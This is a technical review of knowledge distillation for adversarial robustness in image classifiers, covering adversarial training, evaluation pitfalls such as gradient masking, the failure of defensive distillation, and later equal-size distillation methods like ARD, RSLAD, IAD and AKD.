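# Knowledge distillation for adversarial robustness between models of the same size

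## Adversarial training, distillation and the equal-size question

Knowledge distillation trains one neural network, the student, on the outputs of another, the teacher. It is usually used for compression, with a large teacher guiding a student small enough to run on a phone. Adversarial robustness is a network's ability to classify an input correctly after someone has altered it slightly to cause an error. The question here is whether a teacher no larger than its student can also make that student more robust, more accurate on ordinary inputs, or both. Nearly all the evidence comes from image classifiers, and most of it from CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, two collections of tiny colour photographs in ten and a hundred classes.

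### Attacks, and the training that resists them

An adversarial example is an input that looks almost the same as a natural one but that the network gets wrong. To make one, an attacker changes the pixels slightly in the direction that raises the network's loss, the number that measures how far its output is from the correct answer. The perturbation limit, written ε (epsilon), caps how much each pixel may change. On CIFAR it is usually 8/255 per pixel channel, so a colour value on the 0 to 255 scale can shift by at most 8. *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (Mądry, Makelov and colleagues, 2017) points out that some limit is necessary, because an attacker who may change every pixel by more than half the full range can turn any picture into a uniform grey.

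The same paper put adversarial training into the form that researchers still use:

$$\min_{\theta}\ \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty\le\varepsilon} L(\theta,\,x+\delta,\,y)\Big]$$

The inner part of the formula finds the permitted change δ to a training image *x* with true label *y* that most increases the current network's loss *L*. The outer part adjusts the weights θ to reduce the average loss on these changed images. Ordinary training has only the outer part and uses unaltered images.

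Nobody can solve the inner half exactly for a deep network, so researchers usually approximate it with projected gradient descent (PGD). PGD starts at a random point within the limit, computes how the loss changes with each pixel, moves every pixel one fixed step in the direction that raises the loss, moves any pixel that has passed the limit back to it, and repeats. Mądry and colleagues used seven steps of 2/255 in training and twenty steps for their hardest test. They also ran PGD from 100,000 random starting points around individual images and found that the final losses clustered tightly, which they took as a sign that no other gradient-based attack would do much better.

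Network size mattered a great deal in these experiments. Small networks trained against PGD sometimes ended up predicting the same class for every image, although they learned the task well from unmodified images. Larger networks reached a lower adversarial loss. A student that gains robustness from a larger teacher may therefore only be recovering some of the robustness it lacked because it was small. A teacher of the same size doesn't have this advantage over the student, so any gain from it needs a different explanation.

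### The price in clean accuracy

Clean accuracy is the share of unmodified test images that a model classifies correctly. Robust accuracy is the share it still classifies correctly under a stated attack and perturbation limit. The wide residual network that Mądry and colleagues used for CIFAR-10 had 95.2% clean accuracy after ordinary training. After adversarial training, it had 87.3% clean accuracy and 45.8% robust accuracy under 20-step PGD. By comparison, *Adversarially Robust Distillation* (Goldblum, Fowl and colleagues, 2019) reports 94.75% clean accuracy and 0.0% robust accuracy under the same kind of attack for a conventionally trained ResNet-18, a common mid-sized image network.

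*Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy* (Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues, 2018) presents a toy problem in which clean accuracy and robust accuracy provably conflict. Each input has one strong feature that agrees with the label 95% of the time and many weak features, each only faintly correlated with the label. A classifier that averages the weak features is more than 99% accurate because the noise cancels out. But each weak feature leans toward the correct label by only a tiny amount η, so an attacker who can shift every feature by 2η can make them all lean the other way, which reduces the classifier's accuracy to below 1%. A classifier that uses only the strong feature is 95% accurate with or without the attacker. In general, a classifier with clean error *d* on this problem has robust accuracy of at most 19*d*, so 99% clean accuracy allows at most 19% robust accuracy, however much data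 the classifier is trained on.

The theorem covers only this toy problem, so it does not rule out a CIFAR classifier that is both accurate and robust. Tsipras and colleagues make a weaker claim about practice, which is that current networks get some of their accuracy from brittle features and that robust training removes those features. *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy* (Zhang, Xing and colleagues, 2019) splits robust error into ordinary error and boundary error. Boundary error comes from inputs that the model gets right but that lie close enough to a decision boundary for an attacker to push them over. The paper's training method, TRADES, has a weight that sets how much clean accuracy to give up for a smaller boundary error.

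Robust models still have lower clean accuracy than conventionally trained ones. In *VanillaBench*, Bunzel (2026) compared 186 robust models from the public leaderboard RobustBench with conventional models matched by architecture. At a perturbation limit of 8/255, the robust models' clean accuracy was lower by an average of 7.6 points on CIFAR-10 and 17.5 points on CIFAR-100. About half of all the matches used a related architecture rather than the same one. With exact matches only, the CIFAR-100 gap shrinks to 14.0 points, though that comparison includes just ten models. The most robust CIFAR-10 model on the list has 93.6% clean and 75.28% robust accuracy, both far above the 2017 figures. Its clean accuracy is still 5.9 points below that of the best conventional model.

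### Two ways to misread a robustness result

Measured robust accuracy depends on the attack, and for years many published numbers were too high because the attacks were weak. Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, traced part of the trouble to PGD itself. Its fixed step size suits some models and not others. When a network is extremely confident, the gradient of the usual cross-entropy loss also rounds to zero, so PGD has no gradient to use. Multiplying all of a network's logits (the raw class scores before they become probabilities) by a large constant can therefore make the network look robust without changing any of its decisions. This is one form of gradient masking, in which gradient attacks fail although adversarial examples exist.

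Croce and Hein's remedy, AutoAttack, runs four attacks. Two are versions of PGD that set their own step size, one using cross-entropy and the other a loss that ignores the scale of the logits. The third, FAB, looks for the smallest change that causes an error, and the fourth, Square Attack, uses random search without gradients. An image counts as robust only if all four attacks fail on it. Croce and Hein tested 49 published deterministic models and found lower robust accuracy than the original papers reported for all but one, by more than 10 points for 13 of them. One CIFAR-10 model had 79.67% robust accuracy against the cross-entropy attack alone but 40.22% against the full set. The Mądry model dropped only three points, to 44.04%, so adversarial training itself remained effective. AutoAttack can overstate robustness but not understate it, and Croce and Hein proposed it as a minimum test.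 It is still competitive with BETA, a newer attack in the thesis *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025), which matched its results on leading leaderboard models to within a negligible number of images.

The other trap is choosing when to stop training. Longer training rarely hurts test accuracy in ordinary deep learning, but in adversarial training it badly hurts robust test accuracy. Rice, Wong and Kolter (2020), in *Overfitting in adversarially robust deep learning*, named this effect robust overfitting: robust test accuracy jumps shortly after the first cut in the learning rate, then declines while robust training accuracy keeps climbing. The best and final robust accuracies against PGD, converted from their error rates, were as follows.

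| Dataset | Limit | Best checkpoint | End of training |
|---|---|---|---|
| SVHN (house numbers) | 8/255 | 61.0% | 54.4% |
| CIFAR-10 | 8/255 | 56.8% | 48.6% |
| CIFAR-100 | 8/255 | 28.1% | 21.4% |
| ImageNet | 4/255 | 37.3% | 14.5% |

The scores in the "best" column are slightly too high because each is the highest test score seen during the run, not the score at a checkpoint chosen on separate data. This bias is much too small to explain the drop. Smoother learning-rate schedules, weight penalties and the usual image augmentations all failed to eliminate the drop, and none of them beat early stopping.

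Rice and colleagues found that plain PGD training, stopped early, had a robust error of 43.2% on CIFAR-10, level with the 43.4% reported for TRADES. Much of the apparent progress in algorithms had come from the choice of checkpoint. Beating a fully trained, overfitted baseline by five points is therefore very weak evidence that a distillation method improves on adversarial training.

### What a teacher's output contains

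A one-hot label puts all its weight on the correct class. A soft label, the teacher's output, spreads probability over several classes, and the relative probabilities of the wrong classes carry information. *Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network* (Hinton, Vinyals and Dean, 2015) gives the example of a picture of a BMW, which has a very small chance of being mistaken for a garbage truck but a far smaller chance of being mistaken for a carrot. A one-hot label gives both wrong classes zero probability. Soft labels also differ between images of the same class. If one handwritten 2 resembles a 3 and another resembles a 7, the teacher gives more probability to 3 for the first image and to 7 for the second.

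The trouble is that a confident teacher makes these probabilities tiny, say one in a million against one in a billion, and the loss barely registers them. Hinton and colleagues divide the logits by a temperature *T* before the softmax, the function that turns logits into probabilities. Take a teacher with logits of 10, 4 and 0 for three classes. At temperature 1 the probabilities are 99.7%, 0.2% and 0.005%. At temperature 4 they become 77%, 17% and 6%, and the student has something to learn from the second and third classes. The standard distillation loss is

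$$\mathcal{L} = \lambda\,T^{2}\,H\big(p^{(T)}, q^{(T)}\big) + (1-\lambda)\,H\big(y, q^{(1)}\big)$$

where *H* is cross-entropy, *p* the teacher's probabilities, *q* the student's, *y* the true label, and the superscript gives the temperature. The first term pulls the student toward the softened teacher and the second toward the truth, with λ setting the balance. The factor *T*² is there because softening shrinks the gradients by about that amount. Without it, every change of temperature would also change the balance.

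*Self-Knowledge Distillation with Progressive Refinement of Targets* (2020) shows that at temperature 1, the formula reduces to training the student on a weighted average of the teacher's output and the true label, which is label mixing. Label smoothing, which moves a little probability from the correct class to all classes equally, is then distillation from a teacher that gives every class the same probability for every image. Training without a teacher might therefore achieve part of any gain that a teacher provides.

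### Students that beat a teacher of their own size

The best-known evidence that distillation can do more than compress a model comes from outside robustness. In *Born-Again Neural Networks*, Furlanello, Lipton and colleagues (2018) trained a network to convergence, then trained a second with the same architecture and a new random seed on the first one's outputs. On CIFAR-100, the test error of a DenseNet-90-60 (an image network with dense connections between layers) fell from 17.69% for the teacher to 16.69% for the student. All four DenseNets they tried improved. For the smallest, two students with different seeds scored 16.95% and 17.61% against the teacher's 18.25%, so the gain is real, but a good part of its size depends on chance. Repeating the procedure for several generations helped a little more before the gains levelled off.

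The CIFAR-10 results are more mixed than the paper's summary suggests, which describes all students as matching or outperforming their teachers. In the paper's table, three of the eight students do slightly worse, including the largest wide residual network, which has an error of 3.86% compared with its teacher's 3.77%.

Furlanello and colleagues also tested which information from the teacher helped the student. In one test they dropped the soft labels and kept only the teacher's confidence, as a weight on each training image. In another they shuffled the teacher's probabilities among the wrong classes, which destroys the information that a BMW is more like a truck than a carrot. For DenseNet-90-60, either version kept only about a quarter of the one-point gain, so similarity between classes seemed to account for most of it. For the largest DenseNet, shuffling kept more than half of the gain,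 while confidence weighting alone left the student worse than its teacher, so no single explanation fits both networks.

### Two standards of success

In compression the student succeeds if it beats a small model trained alone, even if it stays below its teacher. Hinton and colleagues' experiment on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, is the model case. The large network made 67 test errors, a smaller one trained alone made 146, and the smaller one trained with soft targets made 74. It never caught the teacher and did not need to, because it was cheaper to run. (The comparison is a generous one, since the small network that trained alone had no regularisation of any kind.)

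An equal-size student takes as much compute to run as its teacher, and both must be trained. Maroto, Ortiz-Jiménez and Frossard (2022) estimate in *On the benefits of knowledge distillation for adversarial robustness* that adversarial training with seven-step PGD takes roughly eight times as much compute as ordinary training. Unless the student beats its teacher, one could just use the teacher. The student must also beat the best model of that size trained without a teacher, which, following Rice and colleagues, means one whose training was stopped at the right checkpoint. These two requirements are the same if the teacher is that best model. But if the teacher had extra data or a better training recipe, a student can easily beat a plain baseline without improving on its teacher.

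Two results from Goldblum and colleagues show how much the standard for success matters. They distilled an adversarially trained ResNet-18, with 44.46% robust accuracy under PGD, using only clean images. A smaller MobileNetV2 student kept 38.21%, which is respectable for a phone-sized network that never went through adversarial training. A student with the teacher's own architecture kept 40.13%, which is higher but fails the equal-size standard because it is below the teacher's accuracy. Distillation losses that use attacked images do better. Even so, *Toward Understanding Adversarial Distillation* (Lee and Chung, 2026) reports that a more robust teacher often fails to help and sometimes does harm.

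"Better" can also mean higher robust accuracy, higher clean accuracy, or both. Some researchers combine the two into one number. *Robust Alignment* (2026), for example, compares its method with nine recent attempts to ease the trade-off and ranks them by the mean of clean accuracy and accuracy under AutoAttack. For distillation, that mean can hide which kind of accuracy improved. On CIFAR-100, Maroto and colleagues trained two ResNet-18 students with nearly equal means, 40.8 and 40.7, compared with 38.3 for the same network without a teacher. The student of a conventionally trained teacher gained about five points of clean accuracy and no robustness, while the student of an adversarially trained teacher gained about five points of robustness and no clean accuracy.

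Improving clean accuracy or robustness without reducing the other, as in both of those cases, is a clear gain. If one improves and the other falls, the result is harder to judge, because TRADES can already trade clean accuracy for robustness without a teacher. The student then has to be compared with a model trained without a teacher and tuned to the same clean accuracy, and the result favours distillation only if the student is more robust.

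## Defensive distillation and why it failed

Defensive distillation, an early attempt to get robustness from a teacher of the same size, seemed to meet all of these standards. Papernot, McDaniel and colleagues (2015), in *Distillation as a Defense to Adversarial Perturbations against Deep Neural Networks*, trained a student with its teacher's architecture and reported that attacks on it succeeded less than 1% of the time on MNIST, compared with about 96% for an ordinary network. The student lost almost no clean accuracy. Eight months later, Nicholas Carlini and David Wagner showed that the student was about as easy to fool as any other network; the original attack had failed mainly because of rounding.

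### The method

Defensive distillation has four steps:

1. Train a network on the true labels, with the softmax at a high temperature *T*, such as 20 or 100.
2. Run this network on the training images, still at temperature *T*, and record its probabilities.
3. Train a second network of the same architecture on the same images, again at temperature *T*, with the recorded probabilities as its only labels.
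4. Discard the first network and deploy the second at temperature 1.

Papernot and colleagues reasoned that attackers rely on gradients. If a small change to a pixel barely moves the network's output, the attacker has to change more pixels or change them further. Their derivation of how the output depends on the input simplifies to

$$\frac{\partial p_i}{\partial x_j}=\frac{p_i}{T}\Big(\frac{\partial z_i}{\partial x_j}-\sum_l p_l\,\frac{\partial z_l}{\partial x_j}\Big)$$

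where $p_i$ is the probability of class *i*, $z_i$ its logit and $x_j$ a pixel. For fixed logits, a higher temperature makes this derivative smaller. Deployment returns the temperature to 1, but Papernot and colleagues expected the weights to keep the low sensitivity that they had acquired in training. They offered this as an intuition and left the formal analysis to future work.

### The reported gains

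They tested the method with the Jacobian-based saliency map attack (JSMA), which changes a few pixels by a large amount instead of changing every pixel slightly. They took 100 test images from each dataset and tried to make the network classify each image as each of the nine wrong classes, for a total of 900 attempts per network. An attempt failed if it needed to change more than 112 input values. The success rates were as follows.

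| Training | MNIST | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|
| No distillation | 95.89% | 87.89% |
| Distillation, *T* = 1 | 91% | 92.78% |
| Distillation, *T* = 5 | 24.67% | 67% |
| Distillation, *T* = 20 | 1.34% | 18.23% |
| Distillation, *T* = 100 | 0.45% | 5.11% |

Defensive distillation barely changed clean accuracy. At a temperature of 20, accuracy fell from 99.51% to 99.05% on MNIST and rose from 80.95% to 81.39% on CIFAR-10.

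In the row for *T* = 1, distillation from an equal-size teacher without a raised temperature made little difference on MNIST and brought no improvement on CIFAR-10. This should have been a warning that the protection came from the temperature rather than from the teacher's knowledge of which classes resemble each other.

Papernot and colleagues also measured the network's gradients. The average gradient was below 10⁻⁴⁰ for 8 of the 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images without distillation, and for 7,908 with distillation at *T* = 100. They took this as evidence that the network had become smoother. But they ran their experiments in 32-bit arithmetic, where the smallest positive number is about 10⁻⁴⁵, so most of these gradients were at or near the point where the computer rounds to zero.

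They did not expect attackers to get around the defence. They argued that existing attacks were close to optimal for any model, and that it was unclear how knowing about the distillation would help an attacker. A follow-up, *On the Effectiveness of Defensive Distillation* (2016), reports that the defence also stops the fast gradient sign method, which changes every pixel once, by the same amount, in the direction given by the gradient.

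### How the gradient disappears

Suppose an ordinary network gives an image logits of 6, 1 and 0 for three classes, and the first class is correct. At temperature 1 the probabilities are 99.1%, 0.7% and 0.2%. The gradient of the cross-entropy loss with respect to each logit is the probability minus the label, which gives −0.009, 0.007 and 0.002. These values are small, but an attacker can still use them to see that lowering the first logit and raising the second will increase the loss.

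If the network is trained at temperature 100, the softmax divides every logit by 100, so the network needs logits of 600, 100 and 0 to reach the same probabilities. At deployment the temperature drops to 1 but the logits stay the same, so the second class's probability falls to about 10⁻²¹⁷. The computer stores that as zero and stores the first class's probability as exactly 1. All three gradients become zero. PGD takes its direction from the sign of the gradient, so it takes no step, and the evaluation counts the image as robust.

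This is the form of gradient masking that Croce and Hein described, and it does not change the network's decisions. If an altered image gives the ordinary network logits of 3, 3.1 and 0, it gives the distilled network logits of 300, 310 and 0, and both networks misclassify the image.

Real distilled networks are approximately scaled copies of ordinary ones. In *Defensive Distillation is Not Robust to Adversarial Examples* (Carlini and Wagner, 2016), the absolute values of an image's logits added up to 5.8 on average for an ordinary MNIST network and 482 for one distilled at *T* = 100. The original derivation wrongly assumed that training at a higher temperature would leave the logits unchanged.

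This arithmetic does not depend on a teacher, so a network trained on one-hot labels at temperature 100 and deployed at temperature 1 should look robust for the same reason. The problem is the change of temperature, which is why Chen and Lee (2021) kept the teacher's temperature low when they designed a later distillation method in *LTD*.

### Attacking the logits

Carlini and Wagner first attacked distilled networks with a modified version of JSMA. They divided the logits by *T* before the softmax, which restored the gradients, and simplified the rule for choosing pixels. An MNIST network distilled at *T* = 100 then assigned the attacker's chosen wrong class to 96.4% of images, with 36 pixels changed on average. Against an ordinary network, the attack succeeded on 86% of images and changed 45 pixels on average. These results remove the evidence that distillation makes a network more robust,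 though they don't prove that it makes one less robust, because Carlini and Wagner had adapted the attack to distilled networks.

Their second paper, *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (Carlini and Wagner, 2016), published in 2017, leaves out the softmax entirely. The attacker picks a wrong class *t* and looks for the change δ that minimises

$$\|\delta\|_2^2 + c\,f(x+\delta),\qquad f(x')=\max\Big(\max_{i\ne t} Z(x')_i - Z(x')_t,\ -\kappa\Big)$$

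where $Z(x')_i$ is the logit of class *i*. The first term keeps the change small. The second measures how far the target class is behind the leading class, and with κ = 0 it reaches zero when the target catches up. A search finds the smallest weight *c* that works. In the example above, the second class is behind by 500, and the gradient of that gap is 1 for the first logit and −1 for the second, however large the logits are. A positive κ asks for a more confident mistake, with the target ahead by at least κ.

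Carlini and Wagner built three versions of their attack. One minimises the Euclidean distance between the original and altered images, one minimises the number of changed pixels, and one minimises the largest change to any pixel. All three succeeded on 100% of images on both MNIST and CIFAR-10, whether or not the network was distilled.

That 100% success rate is not comparable with a robust accuracy of zero at a fixed limit, because Carlini and Wagner counted an attack as successful however much it changed the image. The size of the change needed is a more useful comparison. These are the average distances between the original and altered images when the attack targeted a randomly chosen wrong class, with pixel values from 0 to 1.

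| Distance | MNIST, ordinary | MNIST, distilled | CIFAR-10, ordinary | CIFAR-10, distilled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pixels changed | 16 | 19 | 13 | 15 |
| Euclidean distance | 1.76 | 2.2 | 0.33 | 0.60 |
| Largest change to a pixel | 0.16 | 0.18 | 0.013 | 0.023 |

Carlini and Wagner concluded that distillation had added almost no value. For CIFAR-10 that is slightly harsh, since two of the three distances rose by about 80%. But on the usual 0 to 255 scale, the largest change rose only from about 3 to about 6, which is still within the standard limit of 8. Robust accuracy also falls when an image is misclassified as any wrong class, which is easier to cause than misclassification as a randomly chosen one. The distilled network would therefore have very little robust accuracy at 8/255.

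They then repeated the temperature experiment on MNIST. JSMA's success rate fell quickly as the temperature rose, as Papernot and colleagues had found. With the new Euclidean attack, the correlation between temperature and the distance to an adversarial example was −0.05, so raising the temperature did not increase robustness.

Carlini and Wagner also ran a test that needed no gradients from the distilled network. They made adversarial examples on an ordinary network and showed them to the distilled one. With κ at 40, all of them fooled it. Between two ordinary networks, a κ of about 20 was enough, so distillation made this attack a little harder but didn't prevent it.

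Dividing the logits by *T* did not make the fast gradient sign method work against defensive distillation, and Carlini and Wagner said they could not explain why. This matters little for security, because an attacker can use a different attack. *Why Blocking Targeted Adversarial Perturbations Impairs the Ability to Learn* (2019) claims that TGSM, an attack much simpler than Carlini and Wagner's, also gets past the defense.

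Papernot and McDaniel, two of the method's inventors, conceded in *Extending Defensive Distillation* (2017) that attackers could now evade the defence and that it destroyed the gradients instead of reducing the model's error. Their revised version keeps the temperature at 1 throughout and adds a class for suspicious inputs, to which the student gives more weight where the first network was uncertain. On MNIST, its clean accuracy was 97.28%, compared with 98.41% for an undefended network. Attacks transferred from other networks fooled it about as often as direct attacks did, which suggests that it masks gradients less. However, they tested it only on MNIST and called the evaluation preliminary.

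### No robustness to pass on

The main weakness of defensive distillation is arguably that neither network trained on adversarial examples. The teacher learned from clean images and true labels, and the student learned from the same images and the teacher's outputs. Papernot and McDaniel still considered it an advantage that the defender never has to generate adversarial examples.

In the original paper, Papernot and colleagues noted that the student's loss is lowest when its output equals the teacher's on every training image, so in theory the student should converge to the teacher. They hoped that imperfect training would produce a better network instead. This undermines the method, because the teacher was trained conventionally. Such networks have almost no robust accuracy, so a more faithful copy of one is just as fragile.

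Soft labels on clean images can transfer robustness to a student if the teacher is robust. Goldblum and colleagues' equal-size student kept most of its teacher's robust accuracy while training only on clean images. Summarizing later research in *Improving the Robustness/Accuracy Tradeoff Against Adversarial Attacks Using Information Bottleneck Distillation*, Takahashi, Takeishi and colleagues (2026) describe adversarial training as the real source of robustness and distillation as an efficient way to transfer it. If the teacher is not robust, the student must train on attacked images to become robust.

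### Checks against the same mistake

Other defences also relied on gradient masking. In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) examined nine defences from one machine learning conference and found that seven relied on it. They broke six of the seven completely and the other partially. Adversarial training, one of the two defences that did not rely on gradient masking, kept 47% accuracy on CIFAR-10 under their attacks.

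AutoAttack would catch the fault in defensive distillation, because not all of its four attacks depend on the cross-entropy gradient.

If a gradient-free attack works better than a gradient-based one, the gradients are misleading, because an attacker who has the gradients knows more than one who doesn't. Random sampling within the perturbation limit is a similar check, since it should not find adversarial examples that PGD misses. On distilled networks, an attack that reads only the output probabilities can stall too, because those probabilities are stuck at 0 and 1. An attack that uses only the predicted class does not have this problem.

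Raising the perturbation limit is perhaps the easiest way to test whether an attack is failing because the model is robust. The attack's success rate should rise with the limit and eventually reach 100%, since an attacker with no limit can replace the whole image. If it levels off sooner, the attack is failing for some other reason. Papernot and colleagues stopped every attempt at 112 input values, which is 14.3% of an MNIST image. They reported that distillation raised the average change needed to fool the MNIST network from 1.55% of the image to 14.08%. The second figure is almost exactly the limit, so it probably reflects attacks that were stopped there rather than the distance to a real adversarial example.

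These checks do not replace an attack designed for the particular defence. Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019), in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, argue that running even the best existing attacks at their default settings is not enough, because their designers tuned them against older defences. The evaluator has to find out why an attack fails and then remove the obstacle, as Carlini and Wagner did by dividing by *T*. *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (2020) applies this approach to thirteen defences. In most cases, this meant writing a loss suited to gradient descent, choosing a method to minimise it, and revising both after each failed attempt.

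Researchers still skip these checks. *Cutting through buggy adversarial example defenses* (2024) re-examines a defence called Sabre, whose published evaluation included no gradient-free attack and no attack adapted to the defence. There, Sabre had higher robust accuracy against 100 steps of PGD than against the single-step fast gradient sign method, although more steps should make an attack stronger. Correcting one line of code was enough to break Sabre.

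## What the student is trained to match

After defensive distillation failed, researchers combined distillation with adversarial training. The resulting methods differ in whether the teacher receives the clean image or the attacked one, which of the two the student trains on, whether the loss keeps the true label in the target, and how the attack is constructed. Most of these methods were meant for compression, so the sizes of the teacher and student matter for every result. Goldblum and colleagues give the parameter counts of the three networks that appear most often: about 46.2 million for WideResNet-34-10 (a wide residual network), 11.2 million for ResNet-18 and 2.3 million for MobileNetV2.

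In the formulas, *x* is the clean image, *x′* the attacked image, *p* the teacher's probabilities, *q* the student's probabilities and *y* the true label. A superscript (*T*) gives the temperature, which is 1 if there is no superscript. KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of the difference between two probability distributions that is zero only when they are identical.

### The teacher's clean output as the target

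Adversarially robust distillation (ARD), the method of Goldblum and colleagues, minimises

$$\alpha T^{2}\,\mathrm{KL}\big(q^{(T)}(x'),\,p^{(T)}(x)\big)+(1-\alpha)\,H\big(y,\,q^{(T)}(x)\big)$$

PGD finds the attacked image *x′* by raising the cross-entropy between the student's output and the true label, as in ordinary adversarial training. The student then learns to give *x′* the same probabilities that the teacher gives the clean image. The second term trains the student to predict the true label on the clean image, but Goldblum and colleagues usually set α to 1, which removes this term, so the label affects only the attack.

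If a student matched this target perfectly for every permitted change to every test image, its robust accuracy would equal the teacher's *clean* accuracy. No real student comes close to this, but the target doesn't limit the student to the teacher's robustness, which matters a great deal when the two networks are the same size.

Adding the label back to the training target makes the student less robust. With a WideResNet-34-10 teacher and a MobileNetV2 student on CIFAR-10, lowering α from 1 to 0.95 raised clean accuracy from 82.63% to 84.70% but cut robust accuracy under 20-step PGD from 50.42% to 46.28%.

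Goldblum and colleagues also tried four changes to the loss and rejected them all. Matching the teacher on clean images as well, adding the true label on attacked images, and giving the teacher the attacked image each reduced robust accuracy. An attack that maximised the KL term instead of the cross-entropy reduced clean accuracy and did not improve robustness. They give no figures, and later methods adopted all four with better results.

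Zi, Zhao and colleagues (2021), in *Revisiting Adversarial Robustness Distillation*, adopted two of them. Their method, robust soft label adversarial distillation (RSLAD), minimises

$$(1-\alpha)\,\mathrm{KL}\big(q(x),\,p(x)\big)+\alpha\,\mathrm{KL}\big(q(x'),\,p(x)\big)$$

and its attack looks for the *x′* that maximises KL(*q*(*x′*), *p*(*x*)). (The paper's main equation has *x* in place of *x′* in the attack, evidently a misprint, since the attack would then have nothing to maximise.) The true label plays no part in either the target or the attack.

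RSLAD builds on TRADES, which penalises the difference between a network's outputs on the clean and attacked versions of an image. Zi and colleagues describe TRADES as distillation in which the network is its own teacher. RSLAD replaces the network's own clean output with that of a separately trained robust network.

When a WideResNet-34-10 was distilled into a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, the RSLAD student had 51.49% robust accuracy under AutoAttack and the ARD student had 49.19%. A ResNet-18 trained with TRADES and no teacher had 49.23%, so by this measure the ARD student gained nothing from a teacher four times its size.

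Part of RSLAD's advantage came from longer training, as it ran for 300 epochs and ARD for 200. With 300 epochs, ARD reached 49.70% accuracy under AutoAttack. Replacing only its attack with RSLAD's raised this to 50.35%, and replacing only its training loss raised it to 49.94%. Replacing both raised it to 51.49% but lowered clean accuracy by about one point. Zi and colleagues conclude that the attack matters more than the training loss. The evidence for that ranking is thin, because the two single replacements differ by only 0.4 points under AutoAttack, and the training loss matters slightly more under PGD.

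### When the teacher misclassifies the attacked image

A robust teacher still gets many attacked images wrong. In *Reliable Adversarial Distillation with Unreliable Teachers*, Zhu, Yao and colleagues (2021) found that the teacher's accuracy on images made by attacking the student falls steadily during distillation, because the attacks produce harder images as the student becomes more robust. This can't happen in ordinary distillation, where the training images stay the same.

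Their method, introspective adversarial distillation (IAD), gives the student a second target, its own output on the clean image. The simpler version, IAD-I, has this loss in their CIFAR experiments:

$$\mathrm{KL}\big(q(x')\,\|\,p(x)\big)+\gamma\,\mathrm{KL}\big(q(x')\,\|\,q(x)\big),\qquad \gamma = 1-p_y(x')^{\beta}$$

Here $p_y(x')$ is the probability the teacher assigns to the true class on the attacked image. The student's own output gets more weight as this probability falls. The attack is the same as ARD's. γ is zero for the first 60 epochs on CIFAR-10 and the first 80 on CIFAR-100, because the student's output is still too poor to be a useful target. Zi and colleagues print this loss with an additional weight of $p_y(x')^{\beta}$ on the teacher's term, but the IAD-I paper does not include that weight.

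Zhu and colleagues set β to 0.1, which makes the correction milder than the description suggests. If the teacher gives the true class a probability of 0.5, γ is only 0.07, and even at a probability of 0.01 it is 0.37. The teacher's term keeps its full weight in both cases.

The diagnosis also fits IAD-I only partly, because its target is the teacher's output on the *clean* image, which does not get worse as the attacks get harder. The teacher's failure on *x′* shows that the image is difficult, but the target can still be correct. The diagnosis fits the other version, IAD-II, better. IAD-II gives the attacked image to a robust teacher and a conventionally trained one, keeps the true label, and gives the robust teacher less weight where it fails.

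Zhu and colleagues tested networks of equal size, using ResNet-18 as both teacher and student on CIFAR-10. Under AutoAttack, an adversarially trained teacher had 46.70% robust accuracy, its ARD student 48.05% and its IAD-I student 48.66%, though the IAD-I student's clean accuracy was about one point lower than the ARD student's.

### The teacher's output on the attacked image

Adversarial knowledge distillation (AKD), which Maroto and colleagues designed for networks of the same capacity, gives the attacked image to both networks and mixes the true label into the target:

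$$H\big(\alpha\,p(x')+(1-\alpha)\,y,\;\; q(x')\big)$$

The attack again raises the student's cross-entropy on the true label. Maroto and colleagues match the outputs on attacked images to bring the two networks closer together in the region where robustness matters, and they use the true label to make up for the teacher's mistakes. They found that this design improved robust accuracy for same-size students on both CIFAR datasets.

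Suppose there are three classes and the first is correct. The teacher's probabilities on the attacked image are (0.6, 0.3, 0.1), and the teacher's weight α is 0.8. The target for the first class is 0.8 × 0.6 + 0.2 × 1 = 0.68. The targets for the other two classes are 0.8 times the teacher's probabilities, so the full target is (0.68, 0.24, 0.08). If the student's probabilities are (0.5, 0.3, 0.2), the gradient for each logit is the student's probability minus the target, which gives (−0.18, 0.06, 0.12).

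| Class | Student | AKD target | Gradient with AKD | Gradient with a one-hot label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (correct) | 0.5 | 0.68 | −0.18 | −0.50 |
| 2 | 0.3 | 0.24 | 0.06 | 0.30 |
| 3 | 0.2 | 0.08 | 0.12 | 0.20 |

Training moves each logit against its gradient, so both targets raise the first logit and lower the other two. The one-hot label raises the first logit almost three times as strongly as the AKD target does. It also lowers the second logit more than the third, but only because the student gives the second class a higher probability. The AKD target lowers the third logit twice as fast as the second, because the teacher gives the second class a higher probability than the third.

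The two targets also lead to different levels of confidence. Suppose the student later predicts (0.8, 0.15, 0.05). The one-hot gradient for the first logit is −0.2, so training keeps raising it, as it would at any probability below 1. The AKD gradient is +0.12 because 0.8 is above the target of 0.68 for this image, so training lowers the logit.

The label cannot correct every mistake the teacher makes. If the teacher had given (0.3, 0.6, 0.1), the target would be (0.44, 0.48, 0.08), and the wrong class would still have the highest probability. At α = 0.8, the true class fails to get the sole highest target whenever the teacher's probability for some wrong class is at least 0.25 above its probability for the true class.

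### Attacks that search for disagreement

ARD, IAD and AKD all attack by raising the student's loss on the true label, and RSLAD by moving the student's output away from the teacher's clean output. In 2023, Huang, Chen and colleagues, in *Boosting Accuracy and Robustness of Student Models via Adaptive Adversarial Distillation*, introduced AdaAD, whose attack looks for the altered image on which the two networks disagree most:

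$$x^{*}=x+\arg\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty\le\varepsilon}\mathrm{KL}\big(q(x+\delta)\,\|\,p(x+\delta)\big)$$

The student then minimises

$$(1-\alpha)\,\mathrm{KL}\big(q(x)\,\|\,p(x)\big)+\alpha\,\mathrm{KL}\big(q^{(T)}(x^{*})\,\|\,p^{(T)}(x^{*})\big)$$

with α set to 1 in the experiments. The true label does not appear anywhere. If a small change makes both networks mistake a cat for a dog with similar probabilities, the altered image is a good adversarial example for ARD but of no use to AdaAD, because the networks agree on it.

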